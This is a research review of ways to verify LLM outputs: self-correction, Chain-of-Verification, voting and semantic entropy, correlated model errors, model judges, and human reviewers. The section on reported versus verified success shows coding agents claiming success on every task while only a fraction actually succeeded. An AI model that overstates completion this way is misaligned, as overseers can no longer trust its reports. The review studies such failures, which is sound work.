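| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school math problems | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

After checking its own answers, GPT-4 got 13 fewer of the 200 math problems right. GPT-3.5 probably did so badly on the common-sense questions because several options look relevant, and asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it toward a different one. Huang and colleagues tried other wordings of the request on two more models, and none raised accuracy.

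They also found a writing test whose review prompt contained instructions missing from the first prompt. With those instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and a review lowered the score to 75.1. The same probably applies to the orders table, so stating the counting rule in the question is safer than relying on a review to supply it.

Newer evidence is more favorable, at least for answers that are easy to check. According to *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), models can recover from errors that researchers insert into their reasoning, even without special training in reasoning. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models review their own answers. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy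 to check by substitution. Other tasks included reasoning puzzles and expert-level exam questions. The last two columns of the table are derived from the published results.

| Model and task | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, formulas | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, formulas | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice puzzles | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
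| Gemini 3 Pro, multiple-choice puzzles | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, exam questions | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

On the exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro spoiled a larger share of its right answers than it corrected of its wrong ones. Its score still rose slightly, because it had far more wrong answers to correct. If e is the share of answers that are wrong at first, r the share of those that a review corrects, and h the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy rises only if

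$$e \, r > (1 - e) \, h$$

A review that corrects 16% of wrong answers and spoils 27% of right ones helps only if more than 63% of the first answers are wrong. Gemini 3 Pro rarely spoiled a right answer, but it also gained little from review. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while they reason, which leaves fewer errors for a separate review to fix.

### Chain-of-Verification

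Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, replaced the general request for a critique with specific questions:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It receives the question and the draft, and writes questions that would test the draft's claims.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It receives the draft with the questions and answers, and writes a final version.

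In one example, a model's draft list of politicians born in New York included Hillary Clinton. When asked where she was born, the model correctly answered Chicago.

The model should answer its checking questions without seeing the draft, because a model that can see an earlier false statement tends to repeat it. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this with Llama 65B, an early open-weight model, on questions asking for people of a given profession born in a given city. Precision was 17% without checking questions, 29% when the model wrote and answered them in one pass with the draft in view, and 36% when it answered them in a separate prompt without the draft.

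Much of this gain came from deleting names. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. The method removed fewer right names on a harder set of lists, where the version with a separate prompt for every question cut wrong names from 4.05 to 1.52 and right names only from 0.55 to 0.52.

In these experiments the model answered every question from memory. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the method may confirm a wrong answer without outside data. In a data analysis, the model can avoid part of this problem by running code on the table to answer the questions.

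The choice of questions still matters. Suppose the draft gives Q2 revenue in North as 264, which is wrong because one order is counted twice. If the model asks "What do the Q2 amounts in North add up to?", it gets 264 again, which appears to confirm the figure. If it asks "How many different orders does the 264 include?", it gets two, and comparing that with the three rows in the total reveals the duplicate. But if the draft never mentions duplicates, the model has little reason to ask the second question.

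### Majority votes and semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask a model the same question several times. Models usually generate text partly at random, so repeated runs can produce different reasoning. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) prompts a model to reason step by step, samples several lines of reasoning and returns the most common final answer.

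Voting among several answers works well if the right answers match and the wrong ones differ from one another. Huang and colleagues compared voting with a debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticized one another's answers. On school math problems, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time. When each method used nine responses, the debate was right 83.0% of the time and a simple vote 88.2%. The debate improved on a single answer, but the criticism seems to have added nothing beyond the benefit of more samples.

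Counting votes is easy when the answers are numbers. It is harder when they are sentences, because "revenue rose 20%" and "revenue grew by a fifth" mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. The method samples about ten answers to a question. A language model then judges whether each answer implies the other, and two answers belong to the same group if the implication holds in both directions. In the simplest version, p<sub>k</sub> is the share of answers in group k, and the semantic entropy is

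$$-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose that six of ten analyses of the orders report a rise of 20%, three report a rise of 32% and one reports a fall of 4%. The entropy is about 0.90, which is a reason to look more closely. If all ten report a rise of 32%, the entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten were right.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, with questions on general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. When a wrong answer was compared with a right one, the wrong answer had higher entropy 79% of the time, while guessing would identify it 50% of the time. Entropy that treated different wordings as different answers identified the wrong answer 69% of the time, and the model's own estimate that its answer was true did so 70% of the time.

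The grouping can go wrong. In one case, the method counted it as uncertainty when some answers gave a full date and others only the year. More importantly, Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect *confabulations*, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, so it does not help when a model makes the same mistake every time.

### When agreement is evidence

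Suppose three checkers judge whether an analysis is sound, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are right is

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If three checkers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always err together, the vote is right 80% of the time, no better than one checker. The middle row below shows a case between these two, where all three fail on the same 10% of analyses and their remaining errors are independent.

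| Errors | Majority is right | All three agree | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 89.6% | 52% | 98.5% |
| Half shared | 86.9% | 73% | 86.2% |
| All shared | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Shared errors make agreement more common and less informative. They also limit how accurate the vote can become. With independent errors, enough extra checkers would bring the vote's accuracy close to 100%, but in the middle row, no number of extra checkers could raise it above 90%.

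Several models could easily make the same mistake with the duplicate in the orders table. Suppose five models are asked only for net revenue growth, and all of them exclude the refund but treat every remaining row as a sale. All five report 65%, so a vote returns 65% and the semantic entropy is zero. Adding a sixth model with the same habit would not help, but simply counting the order numbers would reveal the duplicate.

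### How often models make the same error

Different models share errors often enough to matter when one checks another's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and counted how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
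|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. But accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when their companies and designs differed. Replacing a weak checker with a strong one from another company may therefore add less independence than it seems to.

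Random choice is too low a baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. An error in the answer key would also make several correct models appear to share a mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) partly addresses this. It samples five answers per question from each model and compares all the pairings. For each pair of models, it estimates the expected agreement from how often the other models give the same wrong answer to that question.

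Recent models show the same pattern in law. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

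Manrique and colleagues overstate their case a little when they conclude that voting does not help. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was only about 75%. It did not do better partly because weak models counted as much as strong ones. Still, a vote among 15 independent models with that average accuracy would be right about 98% of the time, so shared errors must have hurt the actual vote substantially. The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and treats this as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence, because at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right about 98.7% of the time.

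*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1–0.3. Averaging n forecasts whose errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ reduces error as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. Three such models are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

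None of these studies measures shared errors in analyses of a supplied table. But the two models that extracted data from knee surgery papers tended to leave out the same details, which suggests that shared errors also occur outside multiple-choice tests.

### Explanations that sway a judge

A model judge receives a question and an answer, often with an explanation or source material, and returns a verdict or a score. Errors the judge shares with the model it is grading bias its verdicts. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were mistaken.

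The explanation that comes with an answer can also bias a judge. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models that can read images. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, but no reference answer. The questions were about charts, medical images and pictures that tend to cause hallucinations. The researchers kept the 96 wrong and 84 right answers fixed and changed only the explanations.

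| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

A plain justification harmed the judging as much as an argument written to persuade. The explanations made the judges more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, but did not clearly change their ability to tell the two apart. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly notice that the judges were rejecting far fewer wrong answers.

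Generic explanations that gave no specific support for the answer made judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from a different question made them much stricter. But on charts, the closest of the three subjects to data analysis, a plain justification lowered the share of wrong answers that judges rejected from 43.8% to 35.6%. Two judges, however, rejected more wrong answers when given a plain justification. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 28.1% to 38.5%, though Luna became more lenient in a separate test on locating objects in pictures.

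These rejection rates are low partly because the wrong answers were natural mistakes on fairly hard questions. On easy questions with deliberately wrong answers, judges rejected 84% of the answers when they came without an explanation and 77% when they came with a persuasive one.

Cai and colleagues tried five changes to the prompt on ten of the judges. Telling the judge to decide conservatively worked best, raising the rejection of wrong answers by 25% relative to the rate with persuasive explanations. Telling it to answer the question itself first raised the rate by 13%. A rejection rate of 30%, for example, would rise to about 37% with the first instruction and 34% with the second. Among small open-weight models, the conservative instruction raised the rate by 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B but lowered it by 1.0 point for InternVL3.5 8B.

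A workflow could instead withhold the explanation from the judge, much as Chain-of-Verification withholds the draft. In the orders example, the judge would receive the question, the table and "32%", without the paragraph that makes 32% sound reasonable. But the judge would also lose information it may need, such as an assumption about B2.

### References and records that conflict with a judge's knowledge

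Some judge models don't follow the reference answer they are given, even though having the right answer should make grading easy. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against them. In one example, a judge marked the candidate answer "Lando Norris" as incorrect even though the replacement reference was also "Lando Norris".

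The table shows accuracy on science questions, with replacements taken at random from other questions. Half of the candidate answers match the reference, so guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

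The drop nearly disappeared when the replacement matched the answer the judge would have given. The judges therefore seem able to follow the grading procedure, but rely on what they learned in training when the reference contradicts it. More detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem. Larger models were not reliably better, but GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 did much better.

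A judge model that sometimes overrides the reference answer is useful, because benchmark answer keys contain many errors. But in a company's data, an unusual answer may be correct. If the finance team confirms that the two B2 rows are separate sales, net revenue grew 65%. A judge given 65% as the reference answer might still mark it wrong, because repeated order numbers usually indicate a duplicate.

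Judges can also rely too heavily on the information they are given. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges to detect citations of internet standards that newer documents had replaced. The judges were given the title, date and abstract of both documents. In some tests they were also given a line from a record of replacements, but the researchers had deleted half the record's entries. Where an entry had been deleted, the line wrongly listed the old document as still in force.

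| Judge | Caught from the texts alone (of 24) | Caught with the incomplete record (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

When warned that the record was incomplete, the first three judges again caught most of the errors they had stopped catching, but they also went back to raising false alarms about documents that a newer document had only updated. The test covers one type of error in one collection of documents. The same thing could plausibly happen with the orders if a credit note shows that the customer returned A3 but the status column still reads "paid".

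### Reproducing an analysis from its description

A second model can also try to repeat an analysis instead of judging it. In *AIRepr*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2025) have an "analyst" model write code, a conclusion and a description of its workflow. An "inspector" model receives only the description and basic context, such as file locations, and writes new code. The analysis counts as reproducible if both programs give the same result.

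Zeng and colleagues tested five analysts on 1,032 tasks from three benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the main inspector. Excluding code that failed to run, reproducible analyses were right 64.4% of the time on average, compared with 53.5% for irreproducible ones. Reproducibility is some evidence of correctness, but more than a third of the reproducible analyses were wrong. Task difficulty may explain part of the difference, since models are more likely to solve easy tasks and to describe those solutions clearly.

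About half of the irreproducible workflows left out a necessary step. In another third, the description differed from the code, for instance by naming a different statistical method. When the inspector's objections went back to the analyst, accuracy on the reanalyzed tasks rose by about four percentage points. The models in the study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are much less capable than current ones.

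Reproducibility and correctness can come apart in both directions:

- An analyst writes, "Select North, add up the amounts by quarter and calculate the percentage change." The inspector follows these steps and gets 32%. The analysis is reproducible and wrong.
- An analyst removes the refund and the duplicate, gets 20%, but forgets to mention the duplicate in the description. The inspector gets 65%. The analysis is right and irreproducible.

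The inspector tests whether the description matches the code, but not whether either one answers the user's question. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the two models may also be wrong in the same way, and they intend the method for workflows where a person reviews the description. The method helps there because a reviewer can more easily notice that refunds are missing from a one-sentence description than from a page of code.

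### Reported and verified success

An agent also judges its own work whenever it decides a task is finished. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) compared agents' claims that they had finished with the actual results. Each of the 35 tasks required an agent to install a tool that looks for defects in software, run it on a real project and produce meaningful output. To verify a success, the researchers reran the agent's setup and compared its output with a reference they had built by hand.

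Mini-SWE-Agent, a general coding agent, relies on its language model to decide when to stop. The researchers' own AnalysisAgent works in fixed stages and cannot finish until a model acting as a judge has examined the evidence.

| Language model | Mini-SWE-Agent: reported | Verified | AnalysisAgent: reported | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 100% | 9% | 77% | 54% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% | 97% | 75% |
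| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 57% | 94% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 63% | 97% | 94% |

With three of the four models, Mini-SWE-Agent reported success every time, so its reports did not help identify which tasks had succeeded. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the verified success rate was 57%. The reported rates are averages over three runs, while the verified rates come from one run. Agents typically stopped too early because they had seen a superficial sign of success, such as the tool displaying its help page or running on a small test file instead of the project.

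AnalysisAgent's judge uses the same language model as the agent. It receives a summary of the commands, recent output and the locations of the result files, but not the agent's reasoning. It compares the output with an example based on the tool's documentation. If the judge rejects the agent's claim, the agent gets the reason and continues.

In a separate run with DeepSeek-V3.2, removing the judge lowered verified success from 89% to 69%, or by seven of 35 tasks. Reported success fell from 97% to 77%, so the gap between reported and verified success stayed at eight points. The judge seems to have helped mainly by making the agent keep working, and some of that gain may come from retrying alone. With Gemini as the judge, verified success was 80%, three tasks fewer than when DeepSeek judged its own work. A single run of this size is too small to show that using a different model as the judge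 lowers success, but there was no sign that it helped.

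## What human reviewers catch

Many workflows leave the final check to a person, who may have information that the software lacks, such as what a company means by net revenue. But reviewers often see only an answer and an explanation, and several experiments suggest that people are poor at judging from these whether the answer is right.

### Readers' confidence in fluent answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. The 301 participants never saw these probabilities. They read questions with the model's answer and usually an explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models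 were right only 50–63% of the time.

Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The table shows how often a right answer got a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, where 50% is chance.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
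| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 78% | 59% |

A second experiment compared explanations of around 100 words, explanations of about 25 words, and statements of only how sure the model was. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. A right answer got a higher rating than a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with only the statements.

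Readers responded to phrases such as "I am not sure". Their judgments improved when Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's actual confidence, but this result came from filtering existing responses, not from a separate test. The models are also old, and most participants lacked the expertise to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. When participants replaced the model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time on the same questions.

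### Explanations and false trust

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested which explanations help readers who can't solve a problem themselves. They defined *false trust* as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers judged right}}{\text{all answers judged right}}$$

This measure is the share of wrong answers among those a human reviewer accepts. The participants were high school graduates in five groups of 25. Each judged a model's answers to eight problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

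| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

False trust, by the paper's own formula, was highest when people saw no explanation, although the paper concludes that one-sided explanations and reasoning increase it. The explanations mostly made people accept more right answers. The one-sided argument also made people accept more wrong answers, but the increase was only about four percentage points. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so that difference could easily be chance.

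Participants accepted the fewest wrong answers and showed the least false trust when they saw arguments for and against an answer. This fits earlier fact-checking research cited by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in which presenting both sides reduced overreliance. But participants accepted only about seven fewer wrong answers than with no explanation, and they still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

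Participants were poor at telling whether an explanation had helped them judge an answer. When they rated the full reasoning as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgments were correct.

### Missing steps are the hardest to notice

An explanation of the 32% rise in the orders example could leave out refunds and duplicates without containing a false sentence. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how well people notice such gaps. They showed each of 800 participants one image, a short scenario, and a model's moral judgment with its reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or inserted an invented detail.

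| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

At these rates, a reader's approval multiplies by about 2.7 the odds that the reasoning is sound if the possible error is a contradiction, but only by 1.4 if it is a missing step. Participants who missed an error trusted the model almost as much as those who had read sound reasoning. Confident wording such as "definitely" made people less likely to report errors.

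Moral judgments about images are very different from data analysis, and some readers may have considered a missing step too obvious to need stating. But models that checked the same reasoning also had the most trouble catching missing steps. A model found 31% of them when asked generally to look for errors, and 79%, without more false alarms, when given a list of error types. It found 90% when asked to look only for omissions, but then it also flagged half of the sound explanations. Park and colleagues did not test whether a list would help people as much.

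### Novices who rarely verify

The researchers in these experiments asked people to judge every answer, but people who use a chatbot for their own work may not check at all. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) observed 20 people without training in data visualization as they used ChatGPT to analyze data on films or cars. Each person completed three tasks and wrote down what they learned from the charts.

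Across the 60 sessions, the researchers found only three attempts to verify the data, mostly questions about how ChatGPT had calculated something. In 26 sessions, there was a chart that was hard or impossible to use, a factually wrong conclusion by the participant, or both. Participants still rated their satisfaction 3.9 out of 5 on average. Many cited how clear the charts looked or how well ChatGPT had followed their instructions.

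Two participants got nearly identical line charts of film budgets and revenue that showed opposite trends. One chart used the yearly average and the other the yearly total, a choice the participants had left to ChatGPT. A reader who saw only one chart would have no reason to suspect the other existed. The orders table can produce the same conflict. If an analysis keeps the refund but removes the duplicate, total revenue in North falls by 4% while the average order rises by 44%.

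Participants wrote down 11 wrong conclusions. None was copied from ChatGPT, and ten came from charts with design problems, so checking the chatbot's text would not have caught them. Several participants wanted ChatGPT to justify its choices and expected to trust it more if it did. Given the results on explanations, more trust would not necessarily mean better judgment.

### Full text, passages or an explanation

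A workflow can instead make review a separate step and control what the reviewer sees. Irons and colleagues, at Australia's national science agency, tested three versions of this step with 162 members of the public, 54 per version. Participants checked data that a model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. The data had five fields per article, such as the study's location and main finding, so each person judged 15 answers.

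The model's original answers were all correct, so the researchers had it produce plausible wrong ones and edited these to match the correct ones in style and detail. For example, one article reported that feeding predators had reduced attacks on nests from 53% to 22%. The wrong version described a 70% drop in predator sightings. On average, 30% of the answers that participants saw were wrong.

One group had the full article as a searchable PDF. Another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked most relevant to the answer. The third saw a model's explanation of the answer. The last two columns of the table are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

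| Reviewer sees | Time per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% | 16% |
| Explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% | 2% |

(The times are for correct judgments only.)

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the kinds of mistakes did. Readers of explanations missed about 60% of the wrong answers. About 21% of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 11% for readers of the full article and 9% for readers of passages. Readers of explanations were as confident in their judgments as the other groups.

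Overall accuracy can be especially misleading when errors are rare. If only 5% of the answers were wrong and the catch and false alarm rates stayed the same, readers of explanations would judge about 95% of answers correctly and readers of the full article about 90%. Explanations would look like the better tool even though their readers still missed most of the errors.

For short answers, such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. In an earlier study that Irons and colleagues cite, reviewers who worked from extracts were faster but missed more information.

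The prompt in this experiment told the model to justify why the answer was appropriate, although the model instead explained why some wrong answers were wrong. Participants had read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so they had good reason to treat a one-sided argument as an independent verdict. The experiment therefore shows the danger of asking a model to defend an answer, which also makes model judges more lenient, but it doesn't show that a neutral explanation would do the same harm.

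This experiment probably understates a weakness of passages, which were found by searching for words from the answer itself. Most of the wrong answers were quite unlike anything in the articles, whereas real extraction errors often resemble the source more closely. For the refunded order A3, a search for "paid" could return the invoice and miss the credit note. The participants were not professional reviewers, and the results cover only people who opened the material, because the researchers excluded the other responses.

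### Trials with professional reviewers

Systematic reviews offer a more realistic test because professionals already extract data from studies and check one another's work. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods during six ongoing reviews. A version of Claude extracted the data and a person verified them in one method, while people did all the work in the other. The comparison covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies, and the people who judged disagreements did not know which method had produced each value.

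| | AI, then human check | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of available data found | 89.4% | 86.5% |

The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, though the researchers found it hard to track time consistently. The difference in major errors was too small to distinguish from chance. Missed items were the most common error with both methods. According to an earlier version of the paper, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, the reference standard was an enhanced human extraction, so it may contain errors too.

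These results support having humans verify a model's extraction in place of ordinary human extraction, at least in similar reviews. They don't show how many of the model's mistakes the reviewers caught, because the published summary gives no error rate for the model's output before the check. The models tested, Claude 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet, are much weaker than current ones. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but ones that are harder to spot.

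A smaller randomized trial leaves more doubt about the time saved. In Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, five experienced reviewers completed 20 tasks on papers about mpox, with summaries from OpenAI's o3 for nine of the tasks. The summaries saved an estimated 7.9 minutes per paper, but the margin of error ranged from 1.5 minutes lost to 17.3 minutes saved.

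Accuracy was 100% both with and without the summaries. This is weak evidence that the summaries were safe, because nine error-free tasks are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 28%. One specialist also judged whether the reviewers had captured each paper's intended meaning, which is a looser test than comparing individual values.

Checking also takes time, which limits how much time automation can save. Correcting poor output can take nearly as long as extracting the data by hand. *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials* measured this with ExaCT, an older text-mining tool. Reviewers took a median of 16.4 minutes to extract a trial's data by hand and 13.8 minutes to correct the tool's output. A second reviewer needed only 8.0 minutes to verify a colleague's manual extraction.

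### Choosing what a person should check

Reviewers who can't check everything can use the type of data to judge where errors are likely. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* describes TrialMind, a system that extracts data from clinical studies and links each value to its source text. On immunotherapy studies, its initial extraction was 95% accurate for study design, 74% for patient details and 42% for numerical results. Extracting numerical results often requires choosing the right group of patients and doing a calculation, so these results deserve more of a reviewer's time than the study design.

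Different kinds of data can also need different checks. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a study of health economics papers, found that 25% of the extracted cost data were incorrect. For patient characteristics, 9% were incorrect and 18% were missing. A reviewer can find a wrong cost by comparing it with the paper, but has to search the whole paper for a missing characteristic.

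Another option is to have a person check the values that several models disagree on. In *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026) sorted 22 fields by difficulty, then had four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, extract them from 91 papers on AI in brain imaging. All four gave the same answer for 910 of 1,994 items.

| Difficulty of the field | Items with four matching answers | Matched the experts' answer |
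|---|---|---|
| Low | 524 | 96.6% |
| Medium | 365 | 73.2% |
| High | 21 | 38.1% |

Agreement was strong evidence that an answer was right only for easy fields. These figures use strict matching, which rejects some answers that differ from the experts' only in wording. When Sanlier and colleagues accepted answers with the same meaning, 95.3% of all the unanimous answers were right, but the other 43 were shared errors that a reviewer would never see.

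They then estimated how much work this could save. Under one plan, people skip the unanimous items, quickly check those on which three models agree, and fully review the rest. This would cut the work by about 59%, assuming a quick check takes a fifth as long as a full review. In the ExaCT study, checking a colleague's work took about half as long as extracting the data. With that ratio, the reduction would be about 54%.

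Under a more cautious plan, people skip only the unanimous answers in easy fields, quickly check those in medium fields and fully review those in hard ones. The saving falls only from 59% to 54% under the original assumption about quick checks, while the number of unchecked answers that fail strict matching falls from 129 to 18. Difficulty and agreement together are therefore a much better guide to which answers need checking than agreement alone. Li and colleagues similarly recommend three levels of automation, depending on the type of data, the complexity of the task and the risk.

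Risk matters because some errors change the result more than others. A misspelled customer name in the orders table would not affect the growth rate, but one wrong status changes it from 20% to −4%. If an analysis depends on a few values like that status, a person should check them even when the models' answers all agree.

For a calculated result, the reviewer also needs to see which data went into it. A program could send these facts along with the 32%:

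- The total includes six rows but only five different order numbers.
- Five of the rows have the status "paid" and one has "refunded".
- The calculation excludes one row, an order from South.

Someone who knows that the question asks for paid orders, each counted once, could find both omissions from this list without reading the query. None of these studies tested such a summary.

Reviewers should also check a random sample of the answers that would otherwise skip review, because checking only disputed or difficult items doesn't show how many errors the selection rule misses. If a reviewer checks 100 randomly chosen answers and finds no errors, the error rate among the unchecked answers is probably below about 3%. That estimate assumes the reviewer would recognize an error, so the reviewer should compare each sampled answer with the full source.

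## Checked workflows compared with a single answer

A checked workflow usually calls a model several times, while a single answer takes one call. The extra calls can improve the results even if the checking is useless, because they give the model more chances to find the right answer. RADAR, for example, made fewer silent errors than another multi-step agent, but that comparison doesn't show how either would do against a simpler method with the same budget.

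### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison meets six conditions. Leaving out any of them can make a check look better than it is.

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Same model | A stronger model does the checking, and its skill looks like a benefit of the check |
| Same data | The checked workflow has the file, while the single answer relies on memory |
| Equal computing cost | The workflow makes five attempts and the single answer is one attempt |
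| A control that merely retries | A second attempt fixes a random slip, and the check seems to have fixed it |
| Abstentions counted | A check that withholds most answers leaves few silent errors |
| Scoring independent of the verifier | Errors that the verifier misses count as right answers |

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A check that withholds 900 answers at random cuts the silent errors from 200 to about 20, but 20% of the answers it releases are still wrong. A real verifier might catch 140 of the 200 and miss 60. If researchers then use the same verifier to score the answers that pass, they will count no errors, even though 60 remain.

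Extra attempts can have a large effect on accuracy. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) re-examined nine studies of systems in which several agents work together. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, compared with 71.5% for a debate among five agents and 74.7% for a majority vote on the five agents' initial answers, before any debate. The debate appears to help if it is compared only with a single answer, but it was less accurate than the vote, which also takes less computation.

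Some comparisons tested a multi-agent system against both a single answer and a set of repeated answers. In 123 of these, the system did better than the single answer, but in 53 of those 123 it had no advantage over the repeated answers. Most of those 53 advantages over a single answer were small enough to be due to chance. Six of the nine studies were skeptical audits, so the proportion of advantages that disappear against repeated answers could be lower in the field as a whole.

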